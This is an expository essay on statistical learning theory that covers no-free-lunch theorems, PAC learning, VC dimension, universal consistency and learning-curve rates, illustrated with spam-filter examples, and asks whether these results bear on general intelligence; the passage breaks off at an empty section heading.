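# Do the impossibility theorems for universal learners extend from binary classification to general intelligence?

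## What a universal learner would have to do

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how accurately a rule learned from data can predict new cases, and how much data this requires. One of its basic results, the no-free-lunch theorem, is that no learner succeeds on every problem of sorting items into two classes. Some people infer from such theorems that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn nearly anything a person can, is impossible. Whether that follows depends on definitions, especially that of "universal", which researchers use for at least four different guarantees.

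### Learning from examples

Take a spam filter. Each message is an item x with a label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. An example is a pair (x, y), and the training data are n such pairs. In the basic theory the pairs come independently of one another from one fixed source, the data distribution P, which gives every possible pair its probability. The learner does not know P. A predictor h is a rule that assigns a label to any message, and its error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh message from the same source:

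er(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y)

A learner is a rule one level up. It takes in training data and returns a predictor.

The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, starts with a deliberately naive filter that memorizes every message the user has marked as spam. The filter discards any new message that matches a stored one and sends everything else to the inbox. It makes no mistakes on its training data, but a spammer can defeat it by changing one word. The theory therefore measures error on fresh messages from P, where memory alone is of little help.

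To do better, the filter has to treat some new messages like old ones, and the data do not determine which ones. Suppose every spam message in the training data contains the word "lottery" and arrived on a Tuesday. "Flag lottery messages" and "flag Tuesday messages" fit the data equally well, but they classify a lottery message that arrives on a Friday differently. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of these generalizations over the other.

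A common way to build in a bias is to choose a hypothesis class H before seeing any data. H is a set of candidate predictors against which to judge the learner. For the filter, one could list 1,000 words and let each subset of the list define a predictor that flags a message if it contains at least one word from the subset. H then has 2^1000 candidates, none of which uses the day of the week.

### Probably approximately correct learning

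The usual definition of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Valiant in 1984. The user chooses a tolerable error ε and a tolerable risk of failure δ. A class H is PAC learnable if some learner and some number m(ε, δ) exist such that, for every distribution on which a rule in H is perfect, m examples are enough to give, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor with error at most ε. The smallest such m is the sample complexity. The risk δ is necessary because the training data may, by bad luck, consist of the same message over and over, and the error ε is necessary because even a representative sample misses rare kinds of mail.

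For a finite class the number takes a few lines to work out. Let the learner return any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training data. A bad candidate, one whose error exceeds ε, labels a random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore survives n messages with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Since there are |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εn), and this falls to δ once n reaches

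ln(|H|/δ) / ε

With the 1,000-word list and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 13,923 messages. It depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so about 14,000 examples can be enough to choose among 2^1000 rules. P does not appear in the formula, so the same number applies to a bank's mail and a teenager's.

There is a proviso: some rule in the class has to be perfect. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. Real mail rarely satisfies it, if only because the same newsletter is spam to one reader and welcome to another. The agnostic case drops the proviso and lowers the demand to match. The learner must now come within ε of the best rule in the class, however good or bad that rule is:

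er(learner's predictor) ≤ (lowest error in H) + ε

For a finite class, the number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. More importantly, the guarantee is now relative to the best rule in the class. If the best word-list filter mislabels 30% of the mail, a learner that mislabels 32% meets the agnostic standard for ε = 0.02, even though that error rate is too high for a useful filter. A larger class may contain a better rule, but finding it generally takes more examples.

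### Four meanings of "universal"

A learner might be universal by being best *on average* over all problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) credit Wolpert and Schaffer with ruling this out for two-label problems. Averaged over all such problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right, so a carefully built filter does no better than a coin flip. The average gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the messages, including all those in which the label has nothing to do with the text.

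A second promise is accuracy on every problem after a number of examples fixed before the problem is known. This is PAC learning with the class of all possible rules as H. The corresponding no-free-lunch theorem does not average over problems. As Goldblum and colleagues describe it, for each learner there is some task on which it probably does badly but another learner does perfectly. One such task breaks the promise, even if the learner does well on every task anyone cares about.

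The promise can also be accuracy on every problem *eventually*. Here the learner's error has to approach the best possible error on each distribution as the data grow, with no fixed deadline. Statisticians call such a learner universally consistent. In words, this sounds close to accuracy by a deadline, and the two differ only in the order of two phrases:

- There is a sample size n such that, for every problem, the learner is accurate after n examples.
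- For every problem, there is a sample size n such that the learner is accurate after n examples.

The first statement requires one number that works for every problem, whereas the second allows the number to differ from problem to problem and doesn't require anyone to know it in advance.

The memorizing filter can learn each source of a certain type, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them. Suppose a source sends 2,000 different spam messages, all equally often, and nothing else. The filter mislabels exactly the messages it has not stored, so its expected error is about 61% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 10,000. It learns this source, but slowly. For any n, a source with 2n different messages leaves the filter with an error of at least one half after n examples. A learner biased toward "everything is spam" would have labeled every message from these sources correctly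 from the start.

The same filter passes the eventual test for every source on which each message has one correct label. Messages are finite strings of characters, so for each source some finite collection of them carries nearly all the probability, and enough training data will contain that whole collection. A learner that never generalizes can therefore be universal in this sense, which makes universality a weak guarantee, at least without a statement about how quickly the learner must succeed.

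Bousquet and colleagues use "universal" for the second order of the phrases and "uniform" for the first. They argue for studying the second because the PAC definition lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source stays the same while an engineer collects more data and watches the error fall. This is a good argument, but it does not help an engineer who must decide today how many messages to pay people to label. A uniform number, where one exists, is very useful for that decision. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) takes up the same distinction for empirical risk minimization (ERM), the procedure of choosing the rule in the class with the fewest training mistakes.

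The last of the four promises is *relative*, meaning that the learner is never much worse than the best member of a comparison class. Agnostic PAC learning already has this form. The promise also makes sense when there is no data distribution and messages arrive in any order, even one that a spammer has designed to cause mistakes. The measure is then regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of the class in hindsight. If a filter makes 130 mistakes on 1,000 messages and the best of ten fixed rules makes 100, the filter's regret is 30. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of messages, so that the average regret per message shrinks toward zero. A learner with low regret can still predict badly, because the best of the ten rules may itself predict badly.

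### Sequences and actions

Unlike the spam filter described so far, which learns first and predicts afterwards, a sequence predictor alternates between the two. It sees the symbols x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, predicts xₜ, and finds out what xₜ was before predicting the next symbol. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, compares this to the IQ-test question that begins 2, 4, 6, 8. Successive symbols need not be independent, and the learner usually relies on the dependence between them to make its predictions.

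Success can now mean a limit on the total number of mistakes. Hutter gives a simple method that achieves this. The learner lists the candidate sequences and always predicts with the first one that agrees with everything seen so far. Each mistake eliminates at least one candidate, so if the true sequence is number m in the list, the learner makes at most m − 1 mistakes. But there is no deadline for the last mistake, which may come after ten symbols or ten billion.

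Reinforcement learning adds actions. The learner follows a policy, a rule that chooses each action from the history so far, and the environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. The learner aims for a high total reward. This setting has two difficulties that learning from labelled examples does not. First, the learner sees only the results of the actions it took. For example, a filter that deletes suspicious mail unread gets no feedback on which deleted messages the user wanted. Second, an action can change what happens later, so a single bad choice may do more harm than a single labelling mistake. Regret now measures lost reward instead of extra errors, though its exact definition needs care when the comparison policy would have led to a different history.

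### Programs and simplicity

"Every problem" has to mean every problem of some kind, and one natural choice is every problem that a computer could generate. A function is computable if some program gives its value after finitely many steps on a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. Some well-defined functions are not computable. For example, no program can decide, for all programs, whether they eventually stop (the halting problem).

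A computable procedure can also be impractical. Trying the 2^1000 word-list filters one at a time is computable, but no physical machine could finish. When a perfect rule exists, there is a shortcut, which is to start from all 1,000 words and strike out each one that occurs in a legitimate message. A richer class, such as all programs up to 1,000 bits long, has no comparable shortcut. A modest sample complexity therefore doesn't guarantee that the learning can be done in a reasonable time.

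Computer scientists measure the simplicity of data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them. A string of one million ones has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A typical string of coin flips has no program much shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound by which at most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. A string's exact complexity depends on the programming language, and no program can compute it for all strings.

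A labelling of n messages is a string of n bits, so an average that counts all labellings equally is very nearly an average over patternless ones. Hutter uses "universal" for learners meant for a very large range of environments, typically all computable random processes. He maintains that universal learning is possible despite the no-free-lunch theorems if the data have some computable structure, which need not be specified. This does not contradict Wolpert and Schaffer, because Hutter considers a different set of problems and therefore means something different by success.

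### Five questions to put to every theorem

Results about universal learners, positive and negative, differ along a few lines that their one-sentence summaries tend to leave out. For any such theorem it is worth asking:

1. What does the learner see? It may get independent labelled examples, a sequence with no assumption about its source, or only the rewards of its own actions.
2. What counts as success? Small error, error close to the best in a class, few mistakes in total and high reward are different goals, and a learner can reach one while missing another.
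3. Which problems are allowed? "All labellings", "all distributions on which some rule in H is perfect" and "all computable environments" are very different collections, and an impossibility proof for one need not apply to a smaller one.
4. By when must the learner succeed? The theorem may set one sample size for all problems, allow each problem its own, or limit the number of mistakes without limiting when they occur.
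5. Is computation limited? Many of the theorems count only examples and let the learner compute for as long as it likes, or even use quantities that no program can calculate. Others give it enough data and ask whether it can finish in a feasible time.

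## Binary classification: the no-free-lunch theorem and the VC dimension

No learner can be accurate on every problem by a deadline fixed in advance, even with only two labels and no noise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this in the following form. Let X be the set of possible items, and let the number of examples n be smaller than half the size of X. Then for every learner there is a data distribution P such that

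- some rule f labels every item from P correctly, so er(f) = 0, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the n examples, the learner's predictor has error at least 1/8.

Some learners do succeed on P, since one that ignores its data and always returns f makes no errors. A faster computer would not help, because the theorem covers every function from data to predictors, including uncomputable ones. In the lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2024) proves a version that also covers randomized learners. The bad distribution may depend on the learner and on n, so the theorem does not rule out a learner that eventually learns every distribution, with the amount of data needed depending on the distribution.

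### The proof

A learner that has seen the labels of half the items can infer nothing about the labels of the other half unless something connects the two. The proof covers every possible labelling, so there is no such connection.

1. Choose any 2n items from X and let the source draw each of them with probability 1/(2n). There are 2^(2n) ways to label these items. Each labelling f defines a distribution on which f is perfect.
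2. Fix a sequence of n draws, leaving the labels open. It contains at most n different items, so at least n of the 2n items remain unseen. Let v be one of them.
3. Sort the labellings into pairs that agree everywhere except at v. The two labellings in a pair produce identical training data, so the learner returns the same predictor for both, and that predictor is wrong at v for exactly one of them. Over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong at v exactly half the time.
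4. The same holds for every other unseen item, and the unseen items carry at least half the probability. The error, averaged over all labellings, is thus at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
5. Since this is true for every sequence of draws, it is also true on average over the sequences. But if the expected error averages at least 1/4 over the labellings, some labelling must have an expected error of at least 1/4. Take that one as f.
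6. Let p be the probability that the error on this f exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in all others, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The proof averages over labellings only to show that at least one bad labelling exists. It doesn't require all labellings to be equally likely, or the bad one to occur in practice.

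The figure of 1/8 comes from allowing the learner to see up to half the items. An exercise in the textbook extends the argument to a domain with at least k times as many items as training examples. Some noiseless distribution then gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). For k = 10 this bound is 45%, not much better than guessing.

Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every inference in a formal proof. The formalization follows the textbook's argument, including the pairing in step 3. Hirata proves that the error is strictly above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The formal version assumes at least one training example and a deterministic learner that is measurable, a technical condition needed for the probabilities to be defined.

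### Four messages and two examples

The textbook requires n to be strictly below half the size of X, but the proof uses only 2n items, so four items and two examples are enough. Let the items be messages a, b, c and d, all equally likely. Suppose the two examples drawn are a, which is spam, and b, which is legitimate. Four labellings fit these examples. The table shows how many mistakes two possible predictors make on c and d.

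| True labels of c and d | Predictor marks both legitimate | Predictor marks c spam, d legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| legitimate, legitimate | 0 | 1 |
| legitimate, spam | 1 | 2 |
| spam, legitimate | 1 | 0 |
| spam, spam | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other prediction gives the same four numbers in a different order. One mistake among four messages is an error of 1/4. There are four ways to label a and b, and each leaves four ways to label c and d, so this calculation covers all sixteen labellings.

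Both draws can also land on the same message, which happens a quarter of the time. Three messages are then unseen, and the average error is 3/8. Overall, a learner that repeats the labels it has seen averages

3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 9/32

or about 28%. A learner that contradicts its own training data does worse.

We can find the bad labelling only for a particular learner, such as the previous section's filter, which memorizes spam and passes everything else. This filter errs on exactly the spam messages it has not seen. Any given message is missing from both draws with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so if k of the four messages are spam, the filter's expected error is 9k/64.

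| Spam messages among the four | Number of labellings | Filter's expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 2 | 6 | 28% |
| 3 | 4 | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 56% |

The bad labelling for this filter is "everything is spam". Under that labelling, its error is at least 1/2 whichever training messages are drawn, which is much higher than the minimum the theorem guarantees. For a filter that marks every unseen message as spam, the errors in the table are in reverse order, so the bad labelling is "nothing is spam".

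A learner that flips a coin for each unseen message has an expected error of 9/32 on each of the sixteen labellings. No learner has a better worst case, because a learner's worst case cannot be lower than its average. Inferring nothing about unseen messages therefore minimizes the worst-case error, which is a good reason not to choose learners by their worst case over all labellings.

### Wolpert's average over all labellings

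The averaging theorem mentioned in the previous section has the same name and a similar proof, but a different conclusion. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counts only errors on items outside the training set and gives every possible target equal weight. Every learner then has an average error of exactly 1/2, for any distribution over a finite set of items and any number of examples too small to cover the whole set.

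Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, define equal weight precisely for the case where labels can be noisy. Each item has its own probability of label 1, and all values of that probability between 0 and 1 are equally likely, independently of the other items. Learning that one message is usually spam therefore gives no information about any other message.

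The predictors tie only when the items already seen are left out. In the four-message case, each predictor gets half of the unseen messages wrong on average. The usual measure of error counts every item the source can produce. Over all four messages, the memorizing filter has an average error of 9/32, while a learner that calls everything legitimate has an average error of 1/2.

Equal weight is just as necessary. If only two of the sixteen labellings can occur, "all spam" and "all legitimate", then on unseen messages a learner that copies the label of its first example is always right, and one that predicts the opposite label is always wrong. The worst-case theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on the weights. The copying learner still does badly on at least one of the sixteen labellings.

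Wolpert pointed out in a 1995 working paper that the tie holds for losses that count mistakes but not for some others, such as the squared difference between a numerical prediction and the label. For example, if an unseen item's label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, predicting 0 gives an average squared loss of 1/2, while predicting 1/2 always gives a loss of 1/4.

Wolpert's best-known example is cross-validation, the practice of testing several learners on held-out data and keeping the one with the fewest mistakes. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most mistakes, and by his measure it does equally well on average. His claim concerned what one can prove without assumptions about the targets, and he did not claim that the two methods perform equally well in practice.

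How much this matters depends on whether there is a good reason to weight all learning problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an early criticism by Rao and colleagues that equal weighting describes a completely random universe, in which past examples carry no information about new ones, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well. Wolpert answered that a different weighting could as easily favour one algorithm as another, so anyone who prefers an algorithm must show that the real weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs a justification too, since his equivalence claim rests on a weighting that he has not defended. They also doubt that probabilities over whole learning problems mean anything. They seem right that Wolpert gives no reason to care about the average on which he calls methods equal.

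### Shattering and the VC dimension

Let H be the class of all possible labellings of an infinite domain, such as the set of all finite messages. If H were PAC learnable, then for ε = δ = 0.1 there would be a learner and a number n such that, given n examples from any noiseless distribution, the learner has error at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9. But an infinite domain contains 2n items, so the no-free-lunch theorem supplies such a distribution on which the learner has error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Both numbers exceed 0.1, which is a contradiction, so H is not PAC learnable.

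The proof needed only the labellings of 2n items, so it applies to any class that contains a rule for each labelling of some set of 2n items, however restricted the class is on other items. A class H *shatters* a set of items if, for every labelling of the set, H contains a rule that produces it. The VC dimension of H, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

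A threshold rule labels a number x as 1 when x lies below some threshold. Threshold rules shatter any single point, because the threshold can go on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because no threshold gives the smaller number a 0 and the larger a 1. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many of them. Intervals, which label everything between two endpoints as 1, can produce all four labellings of two points. With three points, they cannot label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0, so their VC dimension is 2.

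The word-list filters of the previous section have VC dimension 1,000. If each of 1,000 messages contains a different word from the list and no other listed word, then any labelling of the messages is reproduced by the filter that flags only the words in the messages labelled spam. The filters cannot reproduce every labelling of 1,001 messages, because there are 2^1001 labellings and only 2^1000 filters.

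In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parts in a rule, but this is not true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single adjustable number θ, which labels x according to the sign of sin(θx). A large enough θ can make the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any labelling of suitably placed points, so the class has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter.

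### Finite VC dimension is exactly what PAC learning requires

If H has infinite VC dimension, it shatters some set of 2n items for every n, so the no-free-lunch argument rules out PAC learning. Conversely, in binary classification, empirical risk minimization PAC learns any class with finite VC dimension, in both the realizable and agnostic cases.

The proof of the converse relies on a counting result, Sauer's lemma. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most

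C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

different labellings of n items, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For fixed d this grows like n^d, much more slowly than the 2^n labellings that exist. Intervals, for example, produce only 211 of the 1,048,576 labellings of 20 points.

An infinite class of finite VC dimension thus behaves, on any finite sample, like a finite class of moderate size. The proof uses this by comparing each rule's error on the training sample of n items with its error on an imaginary second sample of the same size. H labels these 2n items in relatively few ways. For any one labelling, a large gap between the two errors is exponentially unlikely, because chance alone decides which items fall in which sample. Summing these small probabilities over all the labellings shows that, with enough data, the training error of every rule in H is probably close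 to its true error. The rule with the fewest training mistakes is then nearly the best in the class.

With d for the VC dimension, the number of examples required in the realizable case lies between

C₁ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε and C₂ (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and in the agnostic case between

C₁ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² and C₂ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on the class or the distribution. The textbook leaves their values open, so these formulas show how the requirement grows but do not give a number of examples. Sutherland quotes an explicit lower bound for the agnostic case: for any learner, some distribution leaves it at least √(d/(320n)) worse than the best rule in H, with probability at least 1/64. The 1/ε² is therefore a real cost of dropping the assumption that some rule is perfect.

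Thresholds allow an exact calculation. A learner that picks any threshold consistent with the data can have an error above ε only if no example has fallen in a strip of probability ε immediately to the left of the true threshold, or none in such a strip to the right. Each strip stays empty with probability at most e^(−εn), so

ln(2/δ) / ε

examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 74. The word-list filters need many more. Since they shatter 1,000 messages, 500 examples leave any learner with an error of at least 1/8 on some distribution, with probability at least 1/7. At ε = δ = 0.05, the true requirement thus lies somewhere between 501 and the 13,923 examples calculated in the previous section. The upper figure is enough for every distribution on which some filter is perfect. The lower one comes from an unfavourable distribution, and easier sources take far fewer examples: one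 is enough for a source that sends the same message over and over.

### Justification relative to a model

Wolpert's result that a sensible method ties with its reverse seems to conflict with these guarantees. If empirical risk minimization provably comes close to the best rule in a class, it should beat a procedure that picks the rule with the most training mistakes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the discrepancy by distinguishing two meanings of "learning algorithm". A data-only algorithm is a function of the training data alone, while a model-dependent algorithm also takes a hypothesis class or some other model, which the user has to supply.

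On their account the no-free-lunch theorems concern data-only algorithms. Empirical risk minimization becomes one only after somebody has fixed H, and with H fixed it has an inductive bias and fails on some distributions. The general procedure has no such bias of its own. What one can ask of it is that it do well relative to whatever H the user chooses, and it does. For a finite class, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most

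√(ln|H| / (2n))

whatever the distribution. With the word-list filters, about 139,000 messages bring this down to five percentage points. The same algebra applied to the reversed procedure shows that its expected error comes within the same distance of the *worst* rule in H. Given any class whose best and worst rules differ substantially, and enough data, there is no doubt which procedure to use.

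According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert's tie is compatible with the guarantee because, under equal weighting, the best and the worst rule in H both have an error very close to 1/2, provided that n is large enough for the guarantee to be informative. Both procedures then come close to their targets, but predict about as well as chance. Another suggested explanation is that Wolpert's measure leaves out the training items whereas the guarantee includes them, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this is not enough. If items consist of 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely and there are fewer than a million examples, the two measures differ on average by less than one millionth.

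This answer is more careful than the usual one, which is that the real world has regularities. Sutherland, for example, writes that the world is not uniformly random and that experience shows some classes work better than others. That is true and probably enough for an engineer, but it is circular as a reply to a sceptic, because inferring future success from past success is itself an induction. David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century about the assumption that nature is uniform.

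Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead question the demand for a single assumption about the whole world. They draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who hold that Hume confuses the claim that every inductive inference requires some assumption with the claim that all inductive inferences require the same one. The second claim does not follow from the first. For example, a spam filter relies on an assumption about the words in mail, while a medical test relies on one about blood.

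A reviewer of their paper objected that empirical risk minimization is biased even before anyone supplies a hypothesis class, because it relies on past data not being misleading. They accept this but answer that the assumption is already part of the learning problem, which specifies independent examples from one fixed source. The answer works, but it narrows the claim, since the guarantee no longer applies if spammers change their methods after the filter has been trained.

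They also concede that the choice of class remains unjustified. Any argument for a particular H rests on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, which leads back to the problem of induction. A follow-up paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), repeats that no class has an absolute justification and that methods can be justified only relative to a class. Part of Wolpert's challenge therefore remains. A user can defend empirical risk minimization against its reverse by mathematics alone, but needs another reason to expect that H contains a good rule.

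The account fits deep learning least well, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. A large neural network has so many adjustable weights that it can represent almost any continuous function, so we learn very little about the bias from knowing which network is the model. Much of the bias seems to come from the training method, stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the training error. It tends to find comparatively simple settings of the weights among the many that fit the data perfectly. Another method could fit the same network to the same data equally well and still generalize much worse, but a bound that depends only on the network's VC dimension would be the same for both methods.

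## Binary classification without a fixed deadline

The no-free-lunch theorem does not settle whether a learner can eventually succeed on every distribution. Some learners do approach the best possible error on every distribution, but no learner has a convergence rate that holds for all of them.

### Nearest neighbours

When labels are noisy, even someone who knew P exactly would make mistakes. Let η(x) be the probability that item x has label 1. The best rule predicts 1 wherever η(x) is above 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Its error, the Bayes error, is the average of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). If 70% of readers regard a certain newsletter as spam, the best rule marks it as spam for everyone and is wrong for the other 30%.

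An item described by d numbers, such as the frequencies of d words in a message, is a point in d-dimensional Euclidean space. The k-nearest-neighbour rule labels a new point by a majority vote among the k closest training points. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that rules of this kind approach the Bayes error on every distribution. The nearest-neighbour rule does so if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero, where n is the number of training points (Devroye and Gyorfi, 1994, *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates*). Setting k near √n satisfies this condition, giving 100 neighbours for 10,000 training points and 1,000 for a million.

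As k grows, the vote averages out the noise. In the newsletter example, a single neighbour's label differs from the new item's with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. A vote among 25 neighbours reduces the error to 30.7%. Because k/n shrinks, the neighbours stay close to the new point, where η usually has nearly the same value. Stone did not have to assume that η varies smoothly, because any η is close to some continuous function except on a set of small probability. The points in that set cannot affect many votes, since a point in d dimensions can be the nearest neighbour of only a limited number of others (two, on a line).

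In Euclidean space, even the one-neighbour rule eventually errs at most twice as often as the best rule. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2025) shows that in a complete metric space, which has a notion of distance and no missing limit points, this bound holds for every distribution exactly when the one-neighbour rule learns every distribution without label noise. Other methods work in more spaces, and according to Bousquet and colleagues, a universally consistent learner exists in any metric space where some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.

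### No learner can promise a speed

Spiegelman and Sacks (1980), in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, proved universal consistency for a related method that averages over all examples within a window around the new point. They also obtained a rate of convergence, but only under restrictions on the problem. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that some restriction is unavoidable. For any learner, any Bayes error strictly between 0 and 1/2, and any sequence a(n) of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, there is a distribution with that Bayes error on which the learner's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than a(n) for infinitely many sample sizes n.

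The sequence can shrink very slowly. For example, a(n) = 1/log₁₀(n) allows an excess error of 25% after 10,000 examples and 10% after ten billion. No learner meets even this schedule on every distribution. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* that a single distribution makes the learner miss the schedule at every n, whereas in fixed-sample theorems the bad distribution changes with n.

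A version without label noise has a short proof.

1. Divide an infinite list of items into blocks with total probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that block j has probability 2^(−j).
2. For each block choose a sample size nⱼ, larger than the ones before it and large enough that a(nⱼ) is below 2^(−j)/8. Put 2nⱼ equally likely items in the block.
3. After nⱼ examples, at least half the block is still unseen. If the labels come from coin flips, the learner's average error within the block is at least 2^(−j)/4. The arithmetic behind the 1/7 in the no-free-lunch theorem then shows that, with probability at least 1/7, the coin flips produce a labelling on which the learner's expected error exceeds 2^(−j)/8, and therefore a(nⱼ).
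4. The same holds for every block, so with probability at least 1/7 the coin flips defeat the learner at infinitely many sample sizes. (If the failures stopped with probability above 6/7, the chance of a failure in some late block would be below 1/7.) At least one labelling therefore does so.

The construction requires an endless supply of rare items with unrelated labels. Real sources may be easier to learn from, but an engineer with 10,000 examples can't infer from universal consistency alone how close a filter is to the best one.

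### Shorter rules, tighter guarantees

A numerical guarantee is possible if it can differ from rule to rule. Let H be the class of all spam filters computable by a program that always gives an answer. H is countable, but it has infinite VC dimension because a program can contain a lookup table for any finite set of messages.

Before seeing the data, we give each rule h its own binary codeword of |h| bits, chosen so that no codeword is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses starts with the codeword for h with probability 2^(−|h|). It cannot start with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

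For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t to e^(−2nt²). Now allow each rule a failure probability of δ × 2^(−|h|). The allowances add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the allowance and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

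er(h) ≤ (training error of h) + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The table gives the last term in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

| Examples | 100-bit rule | 10,000-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 58.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

With 10,000 examples, the bound is informative for the short rule but useless for the long one, where it exceeds the 50% error of a coin flip. The same guarantee for the long rule takes about 96 times as many examples. A learner can use the bound by choosing the rule with the smallest right-hand side. The number of examples it needs then depends on the length of the rule it has to find, but not on how the source distributes its messages.

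In a simple application to cross-validation, Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who uses 20,000 validation examples to choose among 100 million models. They give every model equal weight and state that, with 99% probability, the validation error understates the true error by less than 3.4 percentage points. Their formula gives 2.4 (leaving out the factor of 2 in the denominator produces 3.4), so the bound is tighter than they claim.

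### Three kinds of learning curve

A learning curve is a learner's expected error on one fixed distribution, as a function of n. Bousquet and colleagues asked how quickly learning curves can fall when the class H contains rules with error zero or arbitrarily close to it. For every class with at least three rules, the best guarantee that holds on all such distributions takes one of three forms:

- *exponential*: the error is at most Ce^(−cn);
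- *linear*: the error is at most C/n;
- *arbitrarily slow*: the error goes to zero, but no learner can keep to any schedule.

The positive numbers C and c may depend on the distribution. No class has a best rate between the three forms, such as 1/n² or 1/√n.

Threshold rules illustrate the first two rates. For a given distribution on the whole numbers, the only items that matter are the nearest ones the source ever produces on each side of the threshold. The chance of missing either one falls exponentially with n. On the real line, the source can produce points ever closer to the threshold, so there may be no nearest item, and the best rate is linear. Both classes have VC dimension 1, so PAC theory does not distinguish them.

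A class can even have infinite VC dimension and an exponential rate. Take one block of one message, another of two messages, another of three, and so on. Each rule marks some of the messages in a single block as spam and everything else as legitimate. Since the rules can label a block in every possible way and there are blocks of every size, the class is not PAC learnable. But a source that fits the class sends spam from only one block, which is finite. If the spam messages it sends have probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the memorizing filter's expected error is

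p₁(1 − p₁)^n + … + pₖ(1 − pₖ)^n

which falls exponentially. Larger blocks can take longer to learn, so there is still no common deadline.

| Class | VC dimension | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1 | exponential |
| Thresholds on real numbers | 1 | linear |
| Rules positive only inside one block | infinite | exponential |
| The block rules together with real thresholds | infinite | linear |
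| All rules on whole numbers | infinite | arbitrarily slow |

The cases differ in whether H has an *infinite Littlestone tree*. It has one if a questioner can keep naming items forever, choosing each in light of the labels given so far, such that some rule in H always agrees with those labels, whatever they are. With real thresholds, the questioner can always name another point in the remaining gap. With the block rules, the answer "spam" to the first question leaves only finitely many rules, so the questioning has to end. Classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have exponential rates.

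A *VCL tree* (named for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) is the same game, except that the questioner names one item in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and must be able to continue after every combination of answers. A class with an infinite VCL tree requires arbitrarily slow rates. A class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree has a linear rate.

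Antos and Lugosi had already noticed that classes with infinite VC dimension can have exponential learning curves. Bousquet and colleagues recount that they also found, for every d, a class of VC dimension d with the following property: for any learner, there is a fixed distribution on which its error is at least about d/(2n) for infinitely many n. This matches the uniform PAC rate up to a constant factor, so keeping the distribution fixed as n grows gains almost nothing for these classes.

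The choice of method matters more here than in PAC theory, where any rule with the fewest training mistakes is good enough. Bousquet and colleagues change the block example so that every rule in H marks at least half of its block as spam. If the source sends no spam, a learner that has to return a rule from H must still mark at least half of some block as spam, and its error can fall arbitrarily slowly if it chooses the block badly. A learner can avoid this problem by labelling every message legitimate until the first spam message arrives, although that predictor is not in H.

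### Noisy labels and other extensions

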